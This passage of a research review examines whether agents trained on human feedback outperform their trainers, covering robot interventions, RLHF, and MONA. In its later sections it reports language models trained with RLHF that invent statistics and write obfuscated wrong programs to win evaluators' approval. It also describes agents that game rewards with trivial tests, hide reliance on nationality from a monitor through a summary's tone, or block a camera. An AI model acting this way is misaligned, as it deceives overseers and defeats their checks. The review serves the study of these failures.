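| Pen | 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Walker | 110 | 109 | 107 | 54 |
| Walker | 70 | 100 | 76 | 45 |
| Walker | 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| Hopper | 110 | 109 | 94 | 80 |
| Hopper | 40 | 108 | 104 | 41 |
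| Hopper | 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

In Walker, the agent scored 103 with a trainer who scored 20. When the same trainer took over at random times, the agent scored only 19, so most of the useful information came from when the trainer chose to take over. In Hopper, random takeovers worked surprisingly well, so something besides timing must have helped. Even agents with the weakest trainers had another source of good behaviour, because the agents started with a small amount of recorded data. A policy that simply copied recorded data scored 54 in Pen, 44 in Walker and 65 in Hopper.

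These agents clearly exceeded their trainers' skill, but the simulation was designed to keep the trainers' skill separate from their judgment. When Luo and colleagues made the value function behind that judgment worse, the agents also performed worse.

Their mathematical analysis makes the same separation. Let V* be the best possible return, V_trainer the return of the trainer's own actions, and V_judge the return of the policy that the trainer uses as a standard for judging. Then

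V* − V_agent ≤ min(V* − V_judge, V* − V_trainer) + δε / (1 − γ)

where ε measures how often the agent's actions differ from the trainer's or the standard's, whichever is more. For DAgger, the first term is just V* − V_trainer. Suppose the best return is 100, the trainer would earn 40, and the trainer judges by a standard worth 90. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the last term is 5. RLIF then guarantees a return of at least 85, and DAgger only 35.

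If the trainer judges no better than they act, RLIF's guarantee loses its advantage. The bound allows an agent to do better than either standard but gives no reason to expect it. The bound also assumes that the trainer follows the timing rule and that the learner finds an optimal policy for the intervention reward.

Luo and colleagues also had a person train a real robot arm. The arm learned to insert a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres in 20 minutes, with a 100 per cent success rate. It also learned to unfold a cloth, with a 95 per cent success rate. These results show that human takeovers can be enough to teach a short task. The comparison did not include the operator's own attempts, so we can't tell from it whether the robot outperformed its operator.

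### When people actually step in

In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising simulated robot arms on three tasks. The robot's latest action was about as good when people stepped in as when they didn't. People tended to take over after the robot had spent some time making no progress or losing ground.

People often waited until they could see the trouble before taking over, which suggests that takeovers aren't purely predictions. Waiting takes less foresight than spotting a bad action when it happens. The protocol may have encouraged waiting, because participants were supposed to step in when the robot was failing or progressing too slowly. But stepping in for slow progress means that a robot can't avoid correction by standing still.

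Even a model based on recent progress predicted takeovers poorly. It predicted 61 per cent of them, but only 17.5 per cent of the takeovers it predicted happened. A rule based on the quality of the latest action, similar to the one in the RLIF simulations, predicted 45 per cent, and 11 per cent of the takeovers it predicted happened.

The timing of the penalty also matters. *GAINS* (2026) describes operators' signals as delayed and inconsistent when robots make many decisions a second. *ROVE* (2026) reports that a humanoid robot erasing a whiteboard succeeded 65 per cent of the time when the penalty came after the operator had adjusted to the robot's position, and 50 per cent of the time when it came at the start of the takeover. The earlier penalty mixed the operator's first adjusting movements with the recovery the robot was supposed to learn.

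Teegavarapu and colleagues had four people train simulated robots with six methods. RLIF failed to learn within the budget of 8,000 steps on one task and 12,000 on the other. HG-DAgger made some progress. The best method, Q-OIL, combines a task reward with a bonus for the operator's actions, but keeps the bonus from also rewarding the mistakes that led the operator to take over. RLIF might have succeeded with more training, but its results with simulated trainers evidently don't always hold with people.

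### HIL-SERL: adding a success signal

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced HIL-SERL, a system that rewards the robot for completing the task. An operator first collects camera images of success and failure, and a classifier learns to tell them apart. The robot starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations, and the operator takes over when necessary. HIL-SERL doesn't penalise takeovers. It stores the operator's actions as extra experience, and the learning algorithm learns which of them lead to success.

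HIL-SERL is a hybrid, like the agents that combined approval with environment reward in Mountain Car, but its success signal comes, unusually, from people's examples of finished work. People therefore don't have to write a score by hand or predict where individual movements will lead.

HIL-SERL reached a 100 per cent success rate on every task, usually measured over 100 trials. The tasks included inserting a memory card, assembling a car dashboard with two arms and fitting a timing belt. Training took between 1 and 2.5 hours, except for the timing belt, which took 6. Policies trained to imitate operators succeeded 49.7 per cent of the time on average. Most of these policies were trained with HG-DAgger, using as many training episodes as HIL-SERL and a similar number of interventions.

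The robots trained with HIL-SERL were also faster, averaging 5.4 seconds per task compared with 9.6 for those trained by imitation, because discounting made earlier successes more valuable. In the memory card task, the robot made ten decisions a second with a discount factor of γ = 0.97. A success after 4.8 seconds, HIL-SERL's average, was worth 0.97⁴⁸ ≈ 0.23 at the start, while one after 8.3 seconds, the imitation average, was worth 0.08. Reinforcement learning therefore favours shorter routes, while imitation reproduces the operator's pauses and detours.

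Luo and colleagues call these speeds superhuman, but the slower times used for comparison come from policies that imitated operators, not from the operators themselves. A policy that pauses or needs several attempts can easily be slower than the person it learned from.

### Interventions, success reward or both

Later work compared more combinations on real robots. *Res-HIL* (Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues, 2026) taught a robot to make small corrections to a fixed policy trained on demonstrations. The method combines a success reward, copying of the operator's actions and a small penalty on the three steps before a takeover. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (Zhao, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduced SiLRI, which copies operators closely in situations where they act consistently and relies more on the success reward where they don't.

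| Study and task | Copied interventions, no success reward | Success reward, no interventions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, memory card | 29% | 48% | 100% |
| Luo and colleagues, dashboard | 41% | 0% | 100% |
| Iavorskaia and colleagues, five tasks | – | 0–4% | 88–100% |
| Zhao and colleagues, hanging a decorative knot | 53% | – | 100% |
| Zhao and colleagues, pushing a T-shaped block | 53% | – | 67% |

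All these robots also had demonstrations. Those without interventions had 100 or 200, and the others had about 20. Luo and colleagues tested HIL-SERL on three tasks without demonstrations or interventions, and it never succeeded.

The combination did best in every comparison, but this doesn't show that success reward alone has a performance ceiling. The robots trained for minutes or hours, and a robot that rarely succeeds by chance gets almost nothing to learn from in that time. Interventions help it reach the reward sooner.

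The results for copying look more like a limit set by the quality of the operator's corrections. In the knot task, HG-DAgger did well early in training, then fell to 40 per cent as the operator contributed more clumsy corrections. Zhao and colleagues also compared a skilled operator, who needed 99 steps to push the block into place, with an unskilled one, who needed 125. Across the two operators, SiLRI's success rate stayed around 74 per cent late in training. HG-DAgger averaged 63 per cent at the end, and the lower end of its confidence range fell to 40. This evidence is weak because there was only one training run per operator, but it agrees with the RLIF simulations.

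None of the robots in the table learned from the timing of takeovers alone.

### Did the robots beat their operators?

Zhao and colleagues measured their operators' speed by averaging the length of 20 successful demonstrations per task. SiLRI was faster than the operators at inserting a USB plug and closing a bin. *RL-100* (2025) makes a similar comparison for a robot trained on demonstrations and then with reinforcement learning. In a block-pushing task, the robot completed 20 successful episodes in the time the expert who had supplied the demonstrations completed 17 and beginners completed 13.

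In both cases, the robot exceeded its teacher's skill at operating the robot, which is a narrower skill than doing the task. The operators used a remote control device, and most people can plug in a USB cable by hand faster than they can steer a robot arm to do it. The comparisons also measured speed on short tasks whose goal anyone can recognise, so they provide little evidence about foresight.

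A robot that stays close to the operator's example can be slower. Res-HIL, which only adjusts a policy learned from demonstrations, took 2.7 and 3.4 seconds in successful attempts at the two peg tasks, compared with 2.2 and 2.7 for HIL-SERL. But Res-HIL also learned the two longer cable tasks, which HIL-SERL never solved.

### Corrections carry more than approval

These results may not apply to TAMER-like agents, because a correction contains far more information than a key press. Approval distinguishes only two possibilities, while a single step of correction distinguishes 8⁶ = 262,144 if the operator controls six directions of movement with eight settings for each. A takeover also moves the robot somewhere useful, so the robot may reach the goal and learn from what happens there.

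The Res-HIL experiments support this objection. On the easier peg task, the full method reached 100 per cent success in 8 minutes. Without the penalty for takeovers, it reached 92 per cent in 30 minutes. Without copying the operator's actions, it reached only 20 per cent. So the operator's movements mattered much more than the timing of the takeovers, at least in this method. In SiLRI, removing the copying term only delayed learning by about 13 minutes on the bin task, though the operator's actions remained in the robot's stored experience.

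Many corrections are poor, so they are less informative than the number of possible movements suggests. Teegavarapu and colleagues estimated that operators' actions during takeovers implied routes to the goal 3.16 times as long as the best route, compared with 1.91 times for demonstrations. The operator's action was better than the robot's in only 52 to 70 per cent of corrections, depending on the participant. An operator's decision not to step in is also informative, and *MILE* (2025) uses this information by modelling both the choice to step in and the choice not to.

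The success rates and training times of these robots therefore don't transfer to agents that receive only approval. RLIF's control with random takeovers gives better evidence for such agents, because the trainers still supplied corrective actions and only the timing was random. The drop from 103 to 19 in the walking task shows that a good yes-or-no judgment can add a great deal, but RLIF's agents also learned from the trainer's movements.

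A stop button would provide a cleaner test, because it lets a person reject behaviour without showing an alternative. Luo and colleagues describe a navigation system from 2020 that came close to such a test. It learned to predict the situations in which a person would halt the robot, then avoided them.

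## Language models: when raters cannot tell good work from bad

People who rate a language model's writing usually give less information than a robot's operator, because they only say which answer is better, not how to improve it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) works like the training on video clips, except that people compare written answers to the same prompt. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token counts as an action, but the reward usually comes only once, for the finished text. Raters therefore have to recognise a good answer, but they don't have to foresee where a sentence is going.

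### Summaries that raters preferred to the human ones

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. Reddit users often add a short summary to their posts, and these summaries served as the human standard. Hired raters and the researchers made about 65,000 comparisons, and the researchers trained the reward model on them using the Bradley-Terry formula.

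The language model did not simply maximise the reward model's score r. It maximised

R = r − β log(P_new / P_old)

where P_new is the probability that the model in training writes a given summary and P_old is the probability that it would have done so before reinforcement learning. With β = 0.1, a summary that has become ten times as likely loses 0.23 points. This penalty keeps the model close to the kind of text on which the reward model learned.

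Raters preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable weights) to the posters' own summaries 61 per cent of the time. For a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate the posters, the figure was 43 per cent. A model with 6.7 billion parameters did better than both, and its figure was still about 65 per cent after a correction for the greater length of its summaries. Raters gave a perfect score for overall quality to 45 per cent of its summaries and 23 per cent of the posters'.

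These models wrote better summaries than the Reddit posters they had first imitated, but those posters were not the raters. The posters wrote for other Reddit users and didn't know that the raters would mainly judge how faithfully a summary conveys the post to someone who hasn't read it. Stiennon and colleagues did not compare the models' summaries with summaries by the raters, so the result doesn't show that the models exceeded their trainers' skill.

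The task also suited the raters, because anyone can read a short post and check a summary against it. Raters agreed with the researchers 77 per cent of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73 per cent).

Even so, too much optimisation made the summaries worse. Stiennon and colleagues trained several models against an early version of the reward model, each with a different penalty for moving away from its starting point. As the models moved further away, their summaries first improved and then got worse, until higher predicted reward meant lower human preference. The Atari agents trained on frozen reward models had failed in the same way. Raters could still see that these summaries were bad, so the fault lay in the reward model, and new comparisons could in principle have corrected it.

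### Answers that convinced people without being right

New comparisons can't correct a mistake that raters don't notice. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) uses two tasks that are hard to check. In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, picked one of two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program to solve a difficult coding problem.

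For the questions, they tried two reward models. One was general and was trained on the choices of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two language models' answers. The other was task-specific and was trained on people's judgments of answers and arguments about such passages. For programming, there were too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they simulated a rater. In a pilot study, people had mostly checked programs by running two or three simple tests. The simulated rater therefore approved any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. Its verdicts correlated with human verdicts almost as well as people's verdicts did with each other (0.59 compared with 0.63).

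People then judged answers from the models before and after this training. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments and didn't know which model had produced an answer. The true answers to the questions came from people without a time limit. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests for its problem, an average of 34.

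| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong judgments, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, simulated rater | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the share of correct answers hardly changed. With the task-specific reward model, people were wrong more than half the time.

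The trained models became better at defending wrong answers. They invented statistics or picked out misleading passages, and their arguments contradicted themselves less often. Their incorrect programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, and could pass every test an evaluator wrote. The evaluators worked at least as hard on these programs as on the earlier ones, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds compared with 540) and writing slightly more tests.

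In a control run, Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead. These models gave more correct answers and misled people far less often when wrong. The models could therefore improve, and the original reward had limited them. Most experiments with human feedback lack this control, so this result is better evidence of a limit in the training signal than the flat learning curves in Tetris.

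It is less clear what caused this limit. Evaluators had three minutes for a passage that takes most people about 15 minutes to read, and they were wrong more than 40 per cent of the time even before the training. People with more time would presumably catch more of the errors. But the task-specific reward model learned from the judgments of people who had no time limit, and the language model trained with it still did not become more accurate. Either those people also misjudged some arguments, or the reward model learned their judgments imperfectly. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

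### The "era of experience" argument

Reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that human prejudgment, which means judging an action without seeing its consequences, limits what agents can discover. If a person underrates a strategy, every attempt earns a low reward and the agent learns to avoid the strategy, even if it would have worked. Silver and Sutton want agents to learn from rewards that arise in the environment instead.

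Silver and Sutton also describe RLHF as using human experts in place of machine-estimated values. They emphasise the drawback of this substitution, while Knox and Stone had presented it as an advantage of TAMER.

TechRepublic's *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?* describes one of their examples, AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that performed at medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad. It learned through "continual interaction with a formal proving system", a program that checks whether every step of a proof follows from the previous ones. Such a program accepts any valid proof, so the system can learn an approach even if a mathematician has a low opinion of it.

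The argument is weaker when people can see results before they judge. Deep TAMER's trainers in Bowling could approve an odd-looking throw once it had knocked down all ten pins. The simulated backflip showed that raters can recognise that a strategy works without having thought of it themselves. But seeing the result is not always enough. Evaluators in the programming experiment could run the finished programs, and they still approved nearly half of the wrong ones that the model wrote after training.

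Another objection is that environment reward can itself be wrong. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) discusses this using Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move looked like a blunder but turned out to be brilliant, and a human judge would probably have marked it down. AlphaGo's reward was reliable because winning is exactly what a Go player wants, and the rules define it completely.

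Few practical tasks have such a reward. If an agent earns a high score with a strategy that nobody understands, the strategy may be brilliant or it may exploit a flaw in the score. People can't always tell which, and an agent that searches more thoroughly is more likely to find both kinds of strategy.

### Checkable answers are only as good as the check

The programming experiment by Wen and colleagues shows how much the results of training depend on how programs are checked. Both versions of the training used automatic tests, and no person took part in either. The flawed reward used only the two simplest tests and taught the model to write programs that looked right. The reward for true correctness used all the tests and taught the model to write more correct programs.

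In *RLAnything*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tried to improve the check during training. One language model wrote programs and was rewarded according to the share of tests they passed. A second model wrote additional tests and was rewarded for tests that correct programs passed and incorrect ones failed. A program counted as correct if it passed all the tests supplied with the problem.

On LiveBench, a set of problems not used in training, the programmer's success rate rose from 31.3 to 38.8 per cent when the test writer stayed fixed. When the test writer learned too, its share of valid tests rose from 27.8 to 73.3 per cent, but the programmer's success rate reached only 40.0 per cent. Adjusting the difficulty of the problems as well raised the success rate to 43.2 per cent. Training on checkable answers therefore improved the programmer, though much better tests alone added little.

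The same system also operated ordinary computer programs in OSWorld, a benchmark where people have written a script for each task that checks whether the agent succeeded. A script gives one verdict, +1 or −1, at the end of an attempt that may last 30 steps. Wang and colleagues added a reward model, which was another language model, to judge each step three times as +1 or −1. The agent's reward for a step was

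R = O + (S₁ + S₂ + S₃) / 3

where O is the script's verdict and S₁ to S₃ are the three judgments. Suppose an attempt fails because of one wrong click. The script alone gives every step −1. If the reward model judges the steps correctly, the wrong click gets −2 and each of the good steps gets 0, so the agent can learn which one to change.

Wang and colleagues then removed the script's verdict from the agent's reward and used only the scores from a reward model they had already improved. This agent learned better than one trained only on the script's verdicts. The result appears at first to contradict Silver and Sutton, because learned scores for each step worked better than a measured outcome.

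This is not evidence about human feedback, however, because no person judged the steps. The reward model was also trained partly on the scripts' verdicts. It received a higher reward when its judgments agreed with a combination of those verdicts and its own average judgment, so information about outcomes still reached the agent indirectly. After the joint training, the reward model predicted the final outcome correctly only about 60 per cent of the time, but it agreed with a stronger model's assessment of individual steps 91 per cent of the time. Its advantage was probably that it showed which steps were good, the same advantage that Knox and Stone saw in human reward. The scripts might still have done better in a longer run.

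### MONA: approval instead of outcomes

If a score has flaws, an agent that plans ahead can exploit them over several steps. Farquhar and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, proposed to prevent this by making the agent myopic. Their method, MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), trains the agent to choose the action with the highest

r_immediate(s,a) + r_approval(s,a)

The first term is the reward for the action itself. The second is an overseer's forecast of how much the action will help later. The overseer fills the trainer's role, but can be a program or another language model as well as a person. Nothing that happens after the action affects the agent's reward for it.

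This is close to TAMER, and Farquhar and colleagues cite the earlier findings that human feedback often contains foresight. But they make the agent myopic for a different reason, to remove any incentive to pursue long plans that the overseer wouldn't understand. The maze experiments with high discount factors had instead made the agent less myopic.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three tasks. In the first two, both methods received the same rewards, but only ordinary reinforcement learning let rewards from a later step influence an earlier step.

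In the first task, a language model agent wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Another language model rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem. Ordinary training taught the agent to write trivial tests. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, each with an already sorted list, and then a program that returned the list unchanged.

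To see why, suppose that trivial and thorough tests both get a quality score of 0.9, which counts for a tenth as much as the program's score. The agent's program passes all the trivial tests but only 60 per cent of the thorough ones. Ordinary training compares the totals:

trivial tests: 0.1 × 0.9 + 1.0 = 1.09

thorough tests: 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.6 = 0.69

MONA compares only the rewards for writing the tests, which are 0.09 in both cases, so the agent gains nothing by making its later work easier. In the experiment, the MONA agent earned less measured reward than the ordinary agent, but its programs did much better on a separate set of high-quality tests.

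In the second task, the agent had to summarise a loan application and then accept or reject it from the summary alone. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while the applicant's income and expenses predicted it 70 per cent of the time. The designers wanted the agent to ignore nationality, and a monitor penalised any mention of it in the summary. A correct decision scored +1 and an incorrect one −1, so an agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

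Agents trained in the ordinary way scored well above 0.4 without alerting the monitor. They described the same finances more negatively for applicants of one nationality, then based their decisions on the tone of the summary. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, these agents' scores dropped sharply. The MONA agents scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference.

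The third task was a small grid world in which the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent can block the camera with one box and then push both in, which earns 2 points instead of 1, minus a small penalty per step. Under the designers' intended scoring, the second box cancels the point for the first, so this trick is worth 0 and pushing in only one box is worth 1.

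*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives exact rates from the data Google DeepMind released for neural-network agents in this task. After ordinary training, the agent used the trick in 91.5 per cent of episodes and behaved as intended in 7.7 per cent. After training with MONA, it never used the trick and behaved as intended in 99.9 per cent.

In all three tasks, agents trained with MONA earned less measured reward but did the intended task better. A language model gave the approval in the language tasks, and in the grid world the approval was calculated from a policy that already solved the task properly, so none of the experiments used human approval. They therefore tested MONA with consistent overseers, and the one in the grid world was nearly ideal. When Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the grid world's approval, the myopic agent became less reliable. Letting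 it plan a few steps ahead restored good performance without the trick, but letting it plan much further brought the trick back.

### How far the overseer's foresight reaches

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA limits what an agent can learn. They think a move like Move 37 would be "difficult, if not impossible" for a MONA agent to learn, because the foresight behind it surprised human experts. The agent has no incentive to learn harmful plans that its overseer can't understand, but it also won't learn excellent ones. They therefore did not recommend the method for 2025 systems, whose mistakes they thought people could still detect and correct.

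Even with this limit, the agent can play better than its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval for each action equals what an expert would go on to earn after it, a MONA agent does at least as well as the expert from every situation. Suppose an expert who plays by habit would earn 40 from some position, but a different move would lead to a position from which the same expert would earn 55. An agent that follows the approval takes that move and earns at least 55, since it can make further improvements later. An agent that only imitated the expert would earn 40.

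If approval were based on the best possible policy, the agent would play perfectly. Both results depend on the overseer's forecasts being correct. An overseer who thought the better move led to only 30 would steer the agent away from it, no matter how well the agent could have played afterward.

The overseer can forecast an action's usefulness in different ways. The safest is to approve an action only if it would help the overseer finish the task personally, but this rules out plans that the overseer could judge but not carry out. Farquhar and colleagues usually prefer that the overseer estimate how useful the action will be to the agent. The overseer could also ask a research team or set up a prediction market, where people bet on the result. That would give the overseer more foresight, but the bettors might correctly predict a high score without mentioning that the agent would get it by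 cheating.

If trainers waited to see the outcome, they would not need foresight, but much of the protection would be lost. In one version of the loan task, a fixed copy of the language model made a decision from each summary, and the result of that decision served as the approval. The agent soon learned to influence this model through the summary's tone, and nationality affected the decisions again. Waiting for the result improves trainers' feedback in a game like Bowling, where fallen pins are hard to fake, but it rewards manipulation in tasks where the agent can manipulate the result.

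MONA also does not prevent cheating within a single step. If the overseer rates a whole answer at once, a persuasive defence of a wrong answer, like those that misled evaluators in the question task, is a single step. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate, and combining MONA with methods that help the overseer judge.

Little follow-up work has been published. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) describe the limit much as before, saying that a MONA agent still has an incentive to carry out long plans if the overseer can recognise and forecast their benefits. They say that most of their team's work on helping weak overseers supervise strong systems is now on debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge.

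Heath tested the camera task with approval that was learned instead of calculated from a known solution. Two simple statistical models estimated how likely an action was to lead to the intended behaviour and to the trick, and the approval was the difference between the two estimates. In the best run, the agent never used the trick, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9 per cent of episodes.

That run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most settings had only one run. Heath attributes the low success rate mainly to too little training and points out that an agent that fails at almost everything has no opportunity to cheat. In a full-length run, the agent might learn the task or find and exploit errors in the learned approval.

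## Why agents level off, and when they pass their trainers

Many experiments have trained agents on human judgment, but few measured how well the trainers could do the task themselves. The discounting column shows how much weight the agent gave to future human reward or, in some hybrids, to all future reward.

| Case | Signal | Discounting | Trainer's skill measured? | Agent passed it? | What stopped improvement |
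|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetris | approval | γ = 0 | no | unknown | probably the learning rule and features |
| Mountain Car | approval | γ = 0 | no | unknown | no clear stop in 20 episodes |
| Mountain Car and Cart Pole hybrids | approval and environment reward | γ = 0 for approval in the best methods | no | unknown | no clear limit in the episodes run |
| Maze | approval | γ from 0 to 1 | not compared | unknown | loops of praise at high γ |
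| Atari Bowling | approval | γ = 0 | yes, two games each | 6 of 9 agents | no clear stop in 15 minutes |
| Video clips | comparisons | γ = 0.99 or 0.995 | no | yes for the backflip, otherwise unknown | reward model errors, raters who rewarded partial progress |
| CREW | approval | γ = 0 | no | unknown | no clear stop in 5 to 10 minutes |
| GUIDE and Pref-GUIDE | ratings and environment reward | γ = 0.99 | no | unknown | no clear limit in the time allowed |
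| RLIF with simulated trainers | takeovers | long-term | yes, by design | in 6 of 9 settings | probably the trainer's judgment |
| Robots with a success signal | takeovers, demonstrations and success | long-term | speed only, on some tasks | faster on some tasks | many tasks reached 100% success |
| Summaries | comparisons | one reward per text | no | unknown | exploited reward model |
| Hard questions and programs | comparisons or a simulated rater | one reward per text | no | unknown | wrong answers that evaluators approved |

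Bowling is the only case here where agents learned from approval alone and researchers also tested the human trainers on the same task. In every case where an agent outperformed the real person who trained it, the hard part was execution, and anyone could soon see whether an attempt had worked.

### How approval can lead to a better policy than the trainer's

An agent that imitates its trainer has no obvious way to outperform them. Warnell and colleagues say such agents typically do no better than the demonstrations they learn from. Approval feedback is different because it lets the agent compare the trainer's usual action with others.

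The policy improvement theorem, which has the same form as the guarantee for MONA agents, makes this precise. Let π be the policy the trainer would follow and V_π(s) the return it earns from state s. Let Q_π(s,a) be the return from taking action a once and following π afterwards. If the agent's policy π′ satisfies

Q_π(s, π′(s)) ≥ V_π(s) in every state s,

then π′ earns at least as much as π from every state. If approval ranks actions by Q_π, the action a TAMER agent picks is at least as good as the trainer's own, so the condition holds.

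*Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018) gives a short proof. It assumes that letting the agent choose the first step and the trainer all later ones is no worse than letting the trainer choose every step. The same argument applies to the second step, then the third, and so on, so letting the agent make every choice is also no worse than letting the trainer make them all.

Suppose a robot carries parcels through three halls. In each hall, the usual route takes 5 minutes and a short cut takes 3. When the trainer steers the robot, they follow the usual route out of habit and need 15 minutes. When the trainer watches instead, they have time to think, and in each hall they correctly judge that the short cut would save 2 minutes. The robot learns from this feedback to take all three short cuts and needs only 9 minutes. The trainer only has to judge one short cut at a time and doesn't need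 to work out the 9-minute route.

An agent can pass its trainer and still reach a ceiling. Suppose the trainer wrongly believes that the second shortcut ends at a locked door and disapproves of it. The agent then takes the usual way through that hall and needs 11 minutes, which is still 4 minutes faster than the trainer, but more feedback of the same kind will never get it down to 9.

An agent can level off even when its trainer's judgments are correct. Suppose the robot can spend 1 minute collecting a key that opens a gate and cuts the time through the third hall to 1 minute. The best route then takes 1 + 3 + 3 + 1 = 8 minutes. But the trainer never uses the gate when steering, so if the robot continued as the trainer would, collecting the key would only waste a minute. The trainer therefore correctly disapproves of collecting it, and the agent stays at 9 minutes.

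To get past this limit, the trainer would have to judge each action by what the agent would do next. Once the agent has learned to open the gate whenever it holds the key, collecting the key saves a minute overall and deserves approval. Alternating between judging the current policy and improving it is called policy iteration. If the judgments are exact and the task has finitely many states and actions, policy iteration reaches the best policy in a finite number of rounds. It takes four rounds in a textbook example with 441 states, where the task is to move cars between two rental offices.

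The theorem requires good judgments in every state the agent reaches. This is hard to satisfy because a better policy may take the agent into situations the trainer has never seen. The reward model must also reproduce the trainer's ranking in those situations, often without any feedback from them.

### How much a misjudgment can cost

Trainers make mistakes, so it matters how far small errors can lower performance. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, derived a limit. If every estimated action value is within ε of its true value under the best policy, an agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate loses at most

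2ε / (1 − γ)

compared with the best policy. Here γ is the task's own discount factor, even if the agent is myopic about human reward. *Upper bounds on policy loss* gives a short proof for the return the agent actually earns.

The factor of 2 arises because the estimate for the best action may be too low by ε and the estimate for a worse one too high by ε. The agent can then choose an action worth up to 2ε less than the best one. If it makes this mistake at every step, the discounted losses add up to 2ε + 2εγ + 2εγ² + …, which equals the formula above.

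With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the limit is 2. Suppose an agent chooses between rewards of 1 and 0.8 at every step, forever. Always taking the 1 is worth 10. Taking the 0.8 once and the 1 from then on is worth 0.8 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.8. If the trainer judges both choices to be worth 9.9, the agent may take the 0.8 every time, which is worth 8 in total. It then loses 2, the full limit, even though each judgment is off by only 0.1.

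Key presses are not measured in task points, but a myopic agent only compares actions within a state, so one can rescale or shift a trainer's numbers separately for each state before measuring ε. Errors then hurt performance in close decisions, especially if the agent faces such decisions repeatedly, but not in states where the best action leads by more than 2ε.

Many decisions in Tetris are close, and their consequences can come much later. At γ = 0.99, an error of 0.1 allows a loss of up to 20, and at γ = 0.999 a loss of up to 200. At γ = 1, the formula sets no limit. The theory therefore gives little reason to expect that a trainer whose judgments are nearly right will produce a nearly perfect Tetris player.

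Singh and Yee also warn that a small loss doesn't always mean the agent has nearly succeeded. Suppose the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal 19 moves away. With γ = 0.5, the best route is worth about 0.000004 at the start, so an agent that never arrives loses almost nothing by this measure. The bound also doesn't guarantee that the estimates will be accurate.

### Why praise fades as the agent improves

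The fixed judgments in these examples are a simplification. MacGlashan and colleagues argue that trainers judge an action relative to the agent's current behaviour, so approval follows the advantage, Q(s,a) − V(s).

Suppose three actions are worth 2, 6 and 10. When the agent almost always takes the worst action, V is about 2 and the middle action gets feedback of about +4. When it almost always takes the best action, V is about 10 and the middle action gets about −4. Praise for the best action also shrinks as the agent chooses it more often. If the agent takes the best action half the time and the worst otherwise, V is 6 and the best action gets +4. At 90 per cent, V is 9.2 and the best action gets +0.8. At 100 per cent, it gets 0.

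MacGlashan and colleagues consider this a useful way to teach. The trainer can praise a partial improvement, then withdraw the praise once the agent can do better. Gradually reducing praise also saves effort, because the trainer can concentrate on behaviour that still needs work.

Their algorithm, COACH, adjusts the parameters θ of the agent's policy by

Δθ = α × f × ∇π(s,a) / π(s,a)

where f is the feedback, π(s,a) is the probability of the action, and ∇π(s,a) is the direction of change that raises this probability fastest. Silence changes nothing. Dividing by π(s,a) compensates for the fact that common actions receive feedback more often.

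MacGlashan and colleagues used a wheeled robot to show that weaker praise can make TAMER unlearn good behaviour. They first gave the robot many rapid rewards for staying still when it saw a ball, then trained it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still, but after a single reward for doing so, it drove forward.

The reward was smaller than the model had predicted. Suppose the model predicted 4 for staying and 3 for driving. A reward of 1 with a step size of 0.5 lowers the prediction for staying to 4 + 0.5 × (1 − 4) = 2.5, so driving now has the higher prediction. COACH would have made staying more likely.

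In a robot study, COACH learned all five behaviours, each in less than two minutes. TAMER learned three but failed at the two that combined simpler behaviours. However, the trainer was one of the researchers and deliberately used the teaching strategies that COACH was designed for, so the comparison doesn't show which method would do better with ordinary trainers.

This account predicts that trainers will give less and less feedback as improvement slows, even if they are not tired. A COACH agent should then continue to perform at the same level, while a TAMER agent may get worse if the trainer continues with weaker praise. The sharp drop in feedback in Tetris fits this prediction, but the trainers may instead have been tired or believed that the agent could not improve. Forgetting is a less likely cause of the Tetris plateau. Knox and Stone report that the agent did not unlearn when one of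 them trained it, though most participants stopped too early to test this.

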